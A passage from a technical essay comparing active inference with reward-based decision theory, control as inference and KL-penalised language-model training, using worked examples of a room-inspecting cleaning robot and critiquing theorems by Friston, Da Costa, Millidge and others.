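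Friston and colleagues mention this non-uniqueness in their discussion of the theorem, and write that replacing costs with priors resolves it "in one sense".

### From the theorem to the claim

An argument that leads from the theorem to the claim that any reward can be recast as a prior needs four steps:

- An agent's behaviour is an admissible decision rule.
- Every admissible decision rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
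- That prior can therefore take over the work of the loss function.
- It is the same kind of prior as the one that expresses an active inference agent's preferences.

The theorem establishes only that admissible rules are Bayes rules, not that an agent's behaviour is admissible. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, a paper on a form of psychotherapy, overlooks this distinction when it says the theorem suggests that for any behaviour, including pathological behaviour, some prior belief makes it optimal. The robot that does the opposite of what its camera shows is a counterexample, because no prior makes its rule optimal under the costs given above.

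A review of Bayesian models of the self, *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, states a safer version of the claim, that any behaviour is optimal given some set of priors and some utility function. This is true, but proving it does not require Wald's theorem, because if every outcome has the same utility, every rule is optimal under every prior.

The theorem also cannot remove the loss function, because without a loss there are no risks to compare and "admissible" has no meaning. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* states that for any pair of an admissible decision rule and a cost function, some generative model with prior beliefs makes the decisions optimal. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) drops the word "admissible" but still refers to pairs of behaviours and preferences. In both versions, the prior comes in addition to the cost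 function. The theorems of Da Costa and colleagues about when active inference chooses reward-maximising actions likewise take the reward as given.

The trade described above cannot move the whole loss into the prior. The pessimistic robot still has a loss function, which assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake and so defines what a mistake is. With more than two actions, even less of the loss can move into the prior. Suppose the robot can also send for a human inspector, at a loss of 0.5. In a dirty room, the loss from passing the room is then six times the loss from sending for the inspector. A weight w(s) divides both losses by the same number, so the six-to-one ratio stays in the loss function whatever the prior.

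Finally, the theorem's prior is a belief about which state the world is in, while C describes what the agent wants. The pessimistic robot is the counterpart of a robot that especially dislikes leaving dirt behind, and its prior gives dirt a probability of 0.75. Reading that prior as a preference distribution would imply that the robot prefers dirty rooms to clean ones.

Active inference models normally keep the two apart, as in the synthesis by Da Costa and colleagues, where the distribution for the initial state is separate from the preferences. But the literature calls both of them priors, which makes it easy to slide from one to the other. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, which presents active inference as one of a family of variational methods, gives their common solution as

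P*(x) ∝ P₀(x) exp(−γL(x))

Here γ sets how much the loss counts. The prior P₀ is multiplied by the exponential of the loss, so one can again move a preference from one factor to the other. The paper describes P₀ as encoding "baseline beliefs or preferences". Whether P₀ encodes beliefs or preferences may not matter for a single calculation, but it does matter when new evidence comes in.

A defender of the claim can put a prior directly on future states or observations. The log-reward map does this, and the mountain car example does it with a prior over final states. The mathematics of these constructions does not depend on Wald's complete class theorem. Friston and colleagues claim only that replacing costs with priors is "related to" the theorem.

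### What happens when the prior can learn

The cautious and the pessimistic robot make the same choices as long as neither learns. Suppose they inspect many rooms in a building where the proportion of dirty rooms is unknown, and after each inspection they find out whether the room really was dirty. The cautious robot starts as if it had already seen two dirty rooms and two clean ones, and the pessimistic robot as if it had seen three dirty rooms and one clean one, so their initial probabilities for dirt are 0.5 and 0.75, as before. They inspect 100 rooms, and 10 turn out to be dirty. In the next room, the camera gives a dirty-looking picture.

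| | Cautious robot | Pessimistic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed dirty room | 3 | 1 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of dirt before the 100 rooms | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Probability of dirt after the 100 rooms | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| Probability of dirt after the new picture | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Expected cost of passing | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Expected cost of calling | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Choice | Call | Pass |

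The pessimistic robot still assigns dirt a slightly higher probability than the cautious robot does, but it passes the room. Its aversion to missing dirt was encoded only in its belief that most rooms are dirty, and seeing 100 mostly clean rooms has corrected that belief. The cautious robot has learned the same facts about the building, but its aversion to missing dirt is unchanged.

More data will not make the two robots act alike again. As their estimates converge on the true proportion of dirty rooms, the cautious robot still weights a missed dirty room three times as heavily. To match it, the pessimistic robot would have to keep overestimating the odds of dirt by a factor of three, whatever it observed.

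The demonstrations of control without costs prevent this kind of learning. In their 2009 test, Friston and colleagues switched off further perceptual learning once the car had left the controlled landscape, though they remark that it would be interesting to see the agent adapt. If the car had kept learning, it would have had reason to revise its expectation of being carried to the top, because the new landscape lacked the helpful forces. In the 2012 recipe, the prior puts all its probability on a single set of transition probabilities, so no observation can change it.

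A fixed prior of this kind can replace a cost function because evidence does not revise it. But it is no longer a belief in the ordinary sense, since people's priors about the world do respond to experience. *Learning Priors for Bayesian Computations in the Nervous System* treats it as clear from experiments that such priors can change, and examines how and how fast they do. An active inference agent that learns must therefore let evidence revise some of its priors while protecting those that encode its preferences.

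### Inferring beliefs and preferences from behaviour

Economists found the same trade-off between probability and utility when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Suppose a homeowner pays a high price for flood insurance. She may think a flood is likely, or she may think it unlikely but expect to need money much more after a flood than otherwise. Her expected utility is Σ P(s)U(s, x), where x is the money she has in state s, so her choices depend only on the product of P and U.

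If the utility of money can depend on the state, choices between ordinary bets do not determine a unique set of probabilities. The usual theory avoids this problem by assuming that money is worth the same in every state. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind instead add another kind of evidence, namely what the person would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. This in effect holds the person's beliefs fixed, so that their preferences can be observed separately.

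Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, even when the observer knows how the world works. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption that the agent is rational. The observer must then infer both the reward and how the agent turns rewards into actions. An agent that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, so the observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is getting what it wants or the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because some absurd explanations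 are about as simple as the simplest possible one.

These results count as much against inferring a unique prior from behaviour as against inferring a unique reward, so they give no reason to think that the prior is real and the cost a fiction. An observer who knows the inspection robot's costs and sees it follow its camera can conclude only that its prior for dirt lies between 0.08 and 0.57. An observer who does not know the costs cannot put even these bounds on the prior.

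### Whether the redescription explains anything

Friston and colleagues argue that theories of reward are circular, because optimal behaviour maximises value, but value seems to be just whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They think active inference avoids this circularity because we can ask how the priors arose, for instance through learning or natural selection. But we can ask the same about rewards. Evolution could have given an animal a reward for sugar as easily as a prior expectation of tasting it. And a prior chosen to fit the animal's behaviour explains that behaviour no better than a reward chosen in the same way.

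*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* discusses the problem for psychiatry under the heading "The embarrassment of Bayesian riches". A patient's unusual behaviour might come from sound inference with an unusual prior or from impaired inference, which is likely in dementia and drug-induced psychosis, according to the review. If any behaviour is optimal under some prior and utility function, finding a pair that fits the patient's behaviour does not show whether the inference is sound.

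Defenders can reply that they test particular models, and that the general framework need not be testable. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* describes much of computational neuroscience as a search for the generative model that best explains a subject's choices and responses. A model with a definite prior makes definite predictions, so it can fit the data worse than a rival does. The same is true of reinforcement learning, where the claim that an animal maximises some reward predicts very little until someone specifies the reward.

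This reply is good, but it depends on having data that can separate the models. As long as the inspection robots do not learn, the model with the high cost and the model with the high prior predict every choice equally well, so no amount of data will favour either. The predictions differ in the building where one room in ten is dirty. If each robot makes the choice it considers worse one time in twenty, the cautious robot is 19 times as likely as the pessimistic one to call the cleaner after a dirty-looking picture, and data from a few rooms would be enough to tell the models apart.

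Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) applied this idea to people in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. They define metamers as different combinations of prior and cost that call for the same optimal behaviour. They switched people from one combination to the other and checked whether their behaviour changed. Someone who has only learned good responses by trial and error has no reason to change, while someone who tracks the prior and the cost separately has to relearn both and may make errors in the process. The results supported the Bayesian account in an interval-timing task, but not in a task where people had to adjust their movements to a rotated view of them. A suitable prior and cost could also have described the behaviour in that second task.

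## Goals as priors and goals as evidence: active inference beside control as inference

In the mountain car example, active inference encodes the goal as a prior over final states, so the agent expects to reach it. Control as inference, a formulation of reinforcement learning, leaves the goal out of the agent's model of the world. Instead, the agent assumes that it has succeeded, treats this as evidence, and infers which actions would explain it. The two methods are easy to confuse because both turn planning into probabilistic inference, but their usual objectives differ.

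### Conditioning on success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from an MDP whose reward R(s, a) may depend on the action. For each step he adds a variable with two values, success and failure, and defines

P(success | s, a) = exp(R(s, a))

A reward of 0 makes success certain, and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no reward can be positive. A designer with positive rewards can subtract the highest one from all of them, which does not change the ranking of plans as long as every plan has the same number of steps.

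Suppose that all actions are equally probable to begin with. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions. Given success at every step, Bayes' rule makes its probability

P(τ | success) ∝ [P(s₁) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × exp(Σ R(sₜ, aₜ))

The term in square brackets is the probability of the trajectory under the dynamics, and the exponential is the probability of success given that trajectory. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the bracketed term is the same for every possible trajectory. The most probable trajectory is then the one with the highest total reward, and each unit less of reward divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7.

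The agent can compute a policy from this by working backwards, much as it would with the Bellman equation. Let U(s, a) be the log probability of succeeding from now on after action a in state s, up to a constant. With deterministic dynamics,

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp U(s, a)

The sum runs over actions, and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(U(s, a) − V(s)). When one action is far better than the rest, V(s) is close to the maximum of U, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. When two actions are equally good, V(s) is higher than the maximum by log 2, or about 0.69. The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.69 units of reward to reach a state with two equally good actions instead of one good action and one much worse one.

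Levine proves that, with deterministic dynamics, the inferred policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, summed over steps. Reinforcement learning researchers call this maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The entropy term reflects the preference for keeping options open.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

When outcomes are random, the same inference can favour the worse action. Suppose the cleaning robot has to get to the next floor. Taking the lift gives a reward of −1 because of the wait. On the stairs, the robot is equally likely to arrive safely, with a reward of 0, or fall, with a reward of −10. The expected reward is therefore −5 for the stairs, compared with −1 for the lift. But the probability of success is 0.50 for the stairs and 0.37 for the lift, so given success, the probability that the robot took the stairs is 0.58.

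This is correct as an inference about the past. If we learn that the robot succeeded, it may well have taken the stairs and been lucky. But the posterior also lowers the probability of a fall, from 0.5 to about 0.00005. A robot that uses this posterior as a policy acts as if a fall were that unlikely, when the actual probability is still 0.5. In the recursion, the value of the next state is log E[exp V(s′)], which one very good outcome can dominate however bad the others are. Larger rewards make the problem worse. If all the rewards are ten times as large, the probability of taking the stairs rises to 0.9999.

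Levine's remedy is to approximate the posterior with a distribution in which only the policy can vary:

q(τ) = P(s₁) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

The starting distribution and the dynamics are the true ones. When we put q into the usual variational bound, they cancel, leaving

log P(success) ≥ E[Σ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ))] + constant

The right-hand side is expected reward plus policy entropy, now for random dynamics too. It is a negative variational free energy in which success replaces the observation. The next state now contributes the ordinary average of its value, E[V(s′)], and the robot takes the stairs with probability 0.02.

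The bound stays loose in this example. The log probability of success is −0.83, but the best policy raises the bound only to −1.67, because no policy can make the stairs safer. Closing the gap would bring back the wishful thinking, so the looseness is not a sign of poor approximation, as it ordinarily would be.

Dividing the rewards by a temperature (1/β in the notation of the log-reward map) changes the weight of entropy relative to reward. As the temperature falls to zero, the fixed-dynamics policy approaches one that maximises expected reward alone.

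### The two objectives in one notation

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, extend control as inference to POMDPs so that they can compare it with active inference term by term. Let P(a | s) be the agent's prior over actions. For one future step, with all averages under the agent's forecast, control as inference minimises

L = − E[log P(success | s, a)] + E[H[P(o | s)]] + E[KL[π(a | s) ‖ P(a | s)]]

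and active inference minimises

G = − E[log C(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a)]] + E[KL[π(a | s) ‖ P(a | s)]]

(L also has a term for the divergence of the forecast states from the dynamics, but fixed dynamics make it zero.)

The last term is the same in both objectives. With a uniform prior over actions, it is a bonus for policy entropy, and it drops out if the agent scores fixed action sequences. The first terms also agree, up to the constant log Z, if the reward depends on the observation and the designer obtains C from the reward by the log-reward map with β = 1. The objectives then differ only in their middle terms, which are a penalty for ambiguity in control as inference and a bonus for information gain in active inference.

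Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference explores only at random, through the entropy of its policy, while active inference explores in order to learn. Their conclusion applies to the usual form of control as inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modified form, K-learning, and relates it to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real.

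The middle terms have more in common than they seem to. Epistemic value is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so G contains the ambiguity penalty as well. For a reward on observations, the two objectives differ by a single term and a constant:

G = L − H[Q(o | a)] + log Z

Gottwald and Braun write expected free energy in an equivalent form, with an "extra entropy term" for the predicted observations. It favours actions whose observations are harder to predict. For the robot that starts at even odds and prefers a clean-looking picture with probability 0.9, the scores in nats are as follows, taking log C itself as the reward so that log Z is zero:

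| Action | L | Entropy of predicted picture | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Wait | 1.70 | 0.69 | 1.01 |

Both objectives favour scrubbing here. If C gives a clean-looking picture only 0.6, L still favours scrubbing and G favours waiting.

The ambiguity penalty in L is open to question. It arises because the objective includes the log probability of an observation the agent has not yet made. If the agent instead sums over all the observations it might make, the penalty disappears, and the two objectives differ by the entire epistemic value.

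### The variant that coincides

Information gain enters one objective and not the other because of where each framework puts the preferences. Take the average

E[log Q(s | a) − log P(o, s)]

and split the joint probability P(o, s) into P(o) P(s | o). Active inference replaces P(o) with C(o) and leaves P(s | o) as it was. If the agent infers correctly, the average becomes

− E[log C(o)] − E[log(Q(s | o, a) / Q(s | a))]

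and its second part is the epistemic value. But the same joint probability also splits into P(o | s) P(s). If the agent leaves P(s) alone and replaces P(o | s) with a preference-laden version, P̃(o | s), the average becomes

− E[log P̃(o | s)] + KL[Q(s | a) ‖ P(s)]

which has no information gain in it.

Millidge and colleagues call this second construction "likelihood-AIF", where AIF stands for active inference. They show that it has the same objective as control as inference in an MDP if log P̃(o | s) equals log P(success | s, a), which is the reward. Likelihood-AIF can have hidden states, but it encodes the reward in its observation likelihood, so it no longer has a separate, accurate model of what it would observe in each state. Control as inference keeps that model and adds the success variable to it.

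The exact match holds only for a variant that Millidge and his co-authors constructed for the comparison, and they say that the usual versions optimise subtly different objectives. The paper therefore does not prove that active inference and control as inference are equivalent in general. In his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge claims only that the paper "derives the relationship" between the two.

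Ordinary active inference differs from control as inference even when the agent can see the state. Ambiguity is then zero, and G becomes KL[Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)] plus the term for actions. G still differs from L because it includes the entropy of the predicted states. Millidge and colleagues identify active inference in this setting with KL control and with state-marginal matching, which steers an agent's distribution over states towards a target distribution.

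### Two derivations that join the frameworks

*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) starts from control engineering, where the cost is often the squared distance from a target. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is also a squared distance, plus a constant, so one can rewrite such a cost as a noisy measurement. Suppose a heating controller's cost is twice the squared difference, in degrees, between the temperature and 20 °C. Up to a constant, this is the surprise of measuring exactly 20 °C with a thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of half a degree.

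The controller receives one series of measurements, in which the values up to the present are real and the later ones are targets. A single inference procedure then estimates the past states from the real measurements and finds the actions that make the targets probable. In the demonstration, a simulated system with two state variables runs under random controls for 50 steps before the controller starts steering it toward the target. After the switch, when noise is low, the controller's actions match the standard solution for a linear system with a quadratic cost.

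Imohiosen and colleagues conclude that active inference is control as inference in a partially observed system whose costs are on observations. They consider the success variable less important than earlier comparisons did, since it only extends the method to costs that are not distances. Their conclusion is sound for the objective they use, which applies variational free energy to the future and has no information-gain term. Their derivation therefore does not cover an agent that minimises G.

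Gottwald and Braun explicitly make the same division between two formulations of active inference. In the "direct" one, which they credit to Schwöbel and colleagues (2018), the designer multiplies the generative model by C(o). This is control as inference with P(success | o) = C(o), so log C(o) is the reward. In the more popular formulation, the designer builds expected free energy into the prior over actions, as P(a) exp(−G(a)) rescaled to sum to one, which is not control as inference.

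Gottwald and Braun object to the popular formulation. In variational inference, the agent adjusts its beliefs to fit a fixed target. Here G depends on the agent's forecast, so the target moves as the beliefs change. Active inference models usually ignore this dependence when they update beliefs about states and bring G in when they update beliefs about actions. As Gottwald and Braun point out, perception and action then minimise two different free energies, although a single quantity for both is one of the theory's attractions.

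The direct formulation also has a weakness. Under exact inference, the probability of an action is proportional to P(a) Σ Q(o | a) C(o), which averages preferred probabilities rather than their logarithms. Given the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even gamble between 2 and 0, the agent therefore takes the gamble 61 per cent of the time when β = 1. This is the same problem as in the example of the robot on the stairs, and the designer again has to hold the dynamics fixed.

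Even so, conditioning on success is much better than conditioning on the preferred outcomes themselves. Suppose an agent's preferences, C, give 0.70 to a parcel arriving today, 0.25 to tomorrow and 0.05 to next week. The agent can use a courier, which delivers today one time in a hundred and otherwise next week, or the post, which always delivers tomorrow. If it conditions on preferred outcomes, by drawing a goal from C and then inferring how to reach it, it chooses the courier 75 per cent of the time, because only the courier can deliver today or next week. If it conditions on success, it weights its preference for each outcome by how likely the action is to bring it about, and chooses the courier 18 per cent of the time.

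### One duality or two

In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) treat the difference between the frameworks as part of a more general pattern. They divide a decision problem into the probabilities of trajectories, the return from each trajectory, and a rule for combining the returns into one score. When that rule is the expectation, moving a factor between the probabilities and the returns does not change the agent's choices, as with the two inspection robots. They call this "object duality" and include in it the rewriting of a return as a log probability.

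In an appendix, Rosas and colleagues describe the choice between a prior over outcomes and a success variable as a choice of how to implement object duality. This is a good account of the value term, which is the same in both frameworks up to scale and a constant. The full objectives are still not equal, because epistemic value is not a rewritten return, and the paper includes it as a separate term of expected free energy. Rosas and colleagues also describe their framework as neutral between the philosophies of active inference and reinforcement learning.

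The policy entropy in control as inference belongs to a different category, "assessment duality", which relates returns to the rule that combines them. Replacing the maximum over actions with a soft maximum gives the same result as keeping the maximum and penalising departures from a reference policy.

Their general recursion also has a separate precision for luck, βₛ. An uncertain next state is worth

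(1 / βₛ) log E[exp(βₛ V(s′))]

For the robot's stairs, this is −0.69 when βₛ is 1, which is the value the robot gets from conditioning on success with nothing held fixed. It approaches −5, the value with fixed dynamics, as βₛ goes to 0. When βₛ is −1, it is −9.31, and negative values of βₛ in general give an agent that plans for bad luck. Fixing the dynamics therefore makes the agent neutral about risk, and the designer has to choose this separately from choosing to plan by inference.

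### Training language models with a KL penalty

A language model gives a probability to each possible text. One common way to train it further starts from a reference model π₀ and a reward r(x) for each text x, and looks for the model π that maximises

J = E[r(x)] − λ KL[π ‖ π₀]

The penalty keeps the new model close to the reference. In papers on language models, β usually denotes the penalty's weight, but that β is the inverse of the precision β used above, so this section uses λ instead.

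If we write r(x) as λ log exp(r(x)/λ) and combine the logarithms, the objective becomes

J = λ log Z − λ KL[π ‖ π*], where π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Z does not depend on π, so maximising J means bringing π as close as possible to π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(x)/λ) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), stresses that the divergence from π* differs from the penalty, which measures the divergence from π₀.

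Suppose the reference model gives three replies these probabilities:

| Reward | Reference model | π* when λ = 5 | π* when λ = 1 | π* when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With the penalty, the best model gives all three replies instead of always giving the third. A reply that the reference model never gives has probability zero under π*, whatever its reward.

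This is control as inference with the reference model as the prior over actions instead of a uniform one. The problem of luck does not arise, because adding a chosen word to a text has only one possible result, so a policy can match the posterior exactly. The problem would return if the trainer rewarded whole conversations, since the posterior might then overstate the probability that the user gives convenient answers. To avoid this, the trainer would have to hold the user's behaviour fixed, as Levine does with the dynamics.

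The same training can also be written as active inference. If the text is the observation and there is no hidden state, G is KL[Q(x) ‖ C(x)]. Setting the preference distribution C to π* then gives the same objective as J, apart from scale and a constant. A preference distribution made from the reward alone would leave out π₀. This equivalence does not extend to agents that seek information, because without a hidden state there is nothing to learn about.

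The result describes the model that maximises J, but training may stop at a different one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that trainers can also limit the divergence by stopping once it reaches a threshold, and that using an explicit penalty instead often makes little difference. Its authors do not believe the formal result holds for early stopping, though they add that convergence results are only suggestive of what happens in practice anyway.

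## When active inference provably selects reward-maximising actions

Expected free energy includes a term for entropy or information gain as well as one for reward. An agent that minimises expected free energy may still choose the same actions as one that maximises reward, provided reward is weighted so heavily that the other term only breaks ties. Da Costa and colleagues proved a series of theorems based on this idea in their paper on reward maximisation, circulated in 2020 and published in a journal in 2023.

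They begin with a finite MDP in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward function and plans T steps ahead. With no ambiguity, the expected free energy of an action sequence a is the divergence of the predicted trajectory from the preferred one. If C comes from the log-reward map,

G(a) = −βE[R(s₁) + … + R(s_T)] − H[Q(s₁, …, s_T | a)] + T log Z

Apart from the constant, this consists of expected reward, which β multiplies, and the entropy of the future states, which β leaves alone.

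### Letting β grow

As β goes to infinity, C becomes uniform over the states with the highest reward and zero elsewhere. Da Costa and colleagues find the minimisers of G for each finite β, then determine which ones remain in this limit. They do not put the limiting C directly into G, because the zeros in C would give many plans, and often all of them, an infinite score.

They prove, as a lemma, that every sequence left in the limit maximises expected reward among all fixed action sequences. Dividing G by β does not change the ranking of the sequences, but it removes the factor β from the expected reward and turns the entropy term into H/β. The entropy of T states, each drawn from a set S, is at most T log |S|, so H/β goes to zero as β grows, and any sequence with a lower expected reward eventually ranks below one with a higher expected reward.

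The same argument gives a β that is large enough. Suppose the best sequence a* beats every non-optimal sequence by at least Δ in expected reward. Then for any non-optimal a,

G(a) − G(a*) ≥ βΔ − T log |S|

and the right side is positive whenever

β > T log |S| / Δ

With finitely many sequences there is always some positive Δ, so a finite β suffices in any given problem. For example, with seven states, two steps and a gap of 0.2, any β above 19.5 is enough. No single β works for all problems, because Δ can be arbitrarily small. A gap of 0.002 raises the bound to about 1,950. Below the bound the agent may give up some reward, but never more than T log |S| / β.

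Evaluating G over whole trajectories takes a lot of computation, so many agents add up a separate divergence for each step, as if the states at different times were independent. This leaves the expected reward unchanged, and the separate entropies still sum to at most T log |S|, so the lemma and the bound both hold.

### The standard scheme one step ahead

The lemma concerns the sequence with the lowest G. The standard active inference agent instead gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(−G), adds up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total.

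For a horizon of one step, Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme is Bellman optimal in the limit. A sequence of length one is a single action, so there is nothing to add up, and the most probable action is the one with the lowest G. By the lemma, this action maximises the expected reward of the next state, which is all that Bellman optimality requires when only one step remains.

They also state that the scheme is not Bellman optimal on longer horizons. They explain why but give no worked example, so here is a small one. The cleaning robot has to charge its battery before a shift. The corridor has a slow charger with two sockets, and either one leaves the robot with a 70 per cent charge, worth 0.7. The hall has a fast charger, also with two sockets, but exactly one is free when the robot arrives, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right. The free socket gives a full charge,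 worth 1, and the other gives nothing. The robot sees which socket is free as soon as it enters the hall. Only the final charge earns reward.

The last two columns of the table give −G without its constant, that is, β times the expected reward plus the entropy.

| Plan | Expected reward | Entropy | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, then left socket | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 5.69 |
| Hall, then right socket | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 5.69 |
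| Corridor, then either socket | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 7.00 |
| Hall, then the free socket | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 10.69 |

The plan in the bottom row is a policy, so the standard scheme never scores it. At β = 10, that scheme gives the hall a probability of 0.21 and the corridor 0.79, so the robot takes the corridor and gets 0.7. The Bellman optimal agent goes to the hall and gets 1.

Raising β makes the standard robot do worse. When β is below about 3.5, the robot goes to the hall because the entropy bonus outweighs the difference between 0.5 and 0.7. Once there, it plans again, sees the free socket and uses it, so it earns the full reward, though for a bad reason. As β rises towards the limit in which the theorems hold, the robot switches to the corridor. The lemma is still true, since the corridor is the best of the fixed sequences. Information gain doesn't contribute to the failure, because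 the robot sees every state perfectly.

Da Costa and colleagues attribute the failure to the summation, which includes action sequences that the agent would never go on to choose. This is a real defect at finite β. Suppose that outcomes are deterministic and the agent acts twice. One first action leads to a return of 1 or 0, depending on the second action, and another leads to 0.9 either way. At β = 2, the sums of exp(β × return) are 8.4 and 12.1, so the agent picks the 0.9 option over the better one because both of its sequences add substantially to its total. To rule this out, β must exceed [T log |S| + (T − 1) log |A|] / Δ, where |A| is the number of actions.

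In the limit, however, the best sequence outweighs all the others combined, so adding up the sequences does no harm. The robot still chooses the corridor, because each sequence commits it to a socket before it knows which one is free. If every action had a predictable result, some fixed sequence would do as well as the best policy, and the standard scheme would be Bellman optimal in the limit for any finite T. The negative result therefore means that the scheme has no general guarantee beyond one step, although it can still be optimal there in some cases.

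### Sophisticated inference

The remedy is sophisticated inference, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, describe as a move from asking "what would happen if I did that" to asking what one would then believe. For an MDP, the expected free energy of a single action becomes

G(a | s) = KL[Q(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)] + E[min G(a′ | s′)]

The average is over next states s′, and the minimum is over next actions a′. At the last step, only the first term remains. For the hall, the robot takes the minimum separately for "left free" and "right free", so it scores the plan in the bottom row of the table and goes to the hall at any positive β.

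Da Costa and colleagues prove that an agent using this recursion is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon as β goes to infinity. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With one step left, the result for the standard scheme applies. Now suppose that the agent already acts optimally from the second step onwards. Unrolling the recursion shows that G for each first action is −β times the expected return, given those later actions, minus an entropy, plus a constant. The argument of the lemma then picks out the first action with the highest return. A best first action followed by an optimal policy is itself an optimal policy, which completes the induction. (One line of the published derivation has the wrong sign on the entropy, but the next line has the right one and the result stands.)

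The finite bound also carries over, but Δ is now the smallest amount by which a best action beats a non-optimal one, over all states and times, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the example, Δ is 0.3, the difference between the hall and the corridor.

The recursion works because the divergence between two distributions over trajectories splits into one term per step. Rosas and colleagues give three general conditions for a Bellman recursion. The dynamics must depend on the past only through some summary of it, the return must build up step by step, and the rule for averaging over uncertainty must be consistent with both. The recursive G meets all three conditions, and it is the Bellman equation for an agent whose reward at each step is βR plus the entropy of the next state.

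The agents that Friston and colleagues simulated average over later actions, with weights proportional to exp(−G), whereas the agent in the theorem takes the minimum. At β = 1, a robot planning by averaging would expect to pick the free socket only 73 per cent of the time. The difference vanishes as β grows, because the weights concentrate on the best action.

They also stop searching any branch whose probability falls below 1/16, and no value of β fixes this. Suppose a shortcut leads, with probability 0.05, to a landing from which the robot always falls at the next step. The landing itself carries no penalty and the search stops there, so the calculation leaves out the fall.

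Without such cuts, the search soon becomes unmanageable. With four actions and four possible observations, looking four steps ahead produces 16⁴, or 65,536, branches. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes working backwards from the horizon to fill in a table of expected free energies, as ordinary dynamic programming does with values. The computation grows only linearly with the number of steps, states and actions, so this method is much faster than searching the tree if the agent can see the state. Otherwise, an exact table needs an entry for every belief the agent might reach, and the number of those beliefs can grow as fast as the tree.

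### When the state is hidden

In a POMDP, with preferences over states, G gains the ambiguity term:

G(a) = −βE[R] − H[Q(s₁, …, s_T | a)] + E[H[P(o₁, …, o_T | s₁, …, s_T)]] + T log Z

Da Costa and colleagues prove the counterpart of the lemma for this case: if inference is exact, the sequences that minimise G in the limit maximise expected reward. The proof is almost the same as before. Ambiguity lies between zero and T log |O|, where |O| is the number of possible observations, so it too becomes negligible once we divide by β. For finite β, the result holds if β exceeds T(log |S| + log |O|) / Δ.

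They state the extension for the two planning schemes without a separate proof, but one follows from the belief MDP. In a finite problem with a finite horizon, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, so the induction for sophisticated inference also holds with beliefs in place of states and yields the Bayes optimal policy of the POMDP. The standard scheme again has a guarantee only for one step.

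Friston and colleagues illustrate the need for this kind of planning with a three-armed gambling machine. One outer arm wins and the other loses, but the player does not know which is which. The centre arm pays nothing but reveals which outer arm wins, and a player who has chosen an outer arm cannot switch. Friston and colleagues write that the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory, since every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This is true of agents that compare fixed sequences, but a Bayes optimal agent with two moves pulls the centre arm first, without any bonus for information, because it plans to choose its second move based on what it learns.

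### How the agent breaks ties

Among plans with equal expected reward, the agent in an MDP chooses the one with the highest entropy of future states, at every β. Suppose two waiting rooms give the robot equal expected reward. In one it always parks in the same bay, while in the other an attendant sends it to one of four bays at random. The robot chooses the room with the attendant because the random assignment adds log 4, or about 1.39 nats, to the entropy of its future states.

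Da Costa and colleagues describe this tie-break as keeping options open, but that fits loosely at best, because the attendant's choice gives the robot no new options. An agent has options when its own later choices decide where it ends up, and the entropy of a given plan does not measure that. If all results are predictable, every plan has zero entropy, so the tie-break gives the agent no reason to choose a crossroads over a dead end when both offer the same reward.

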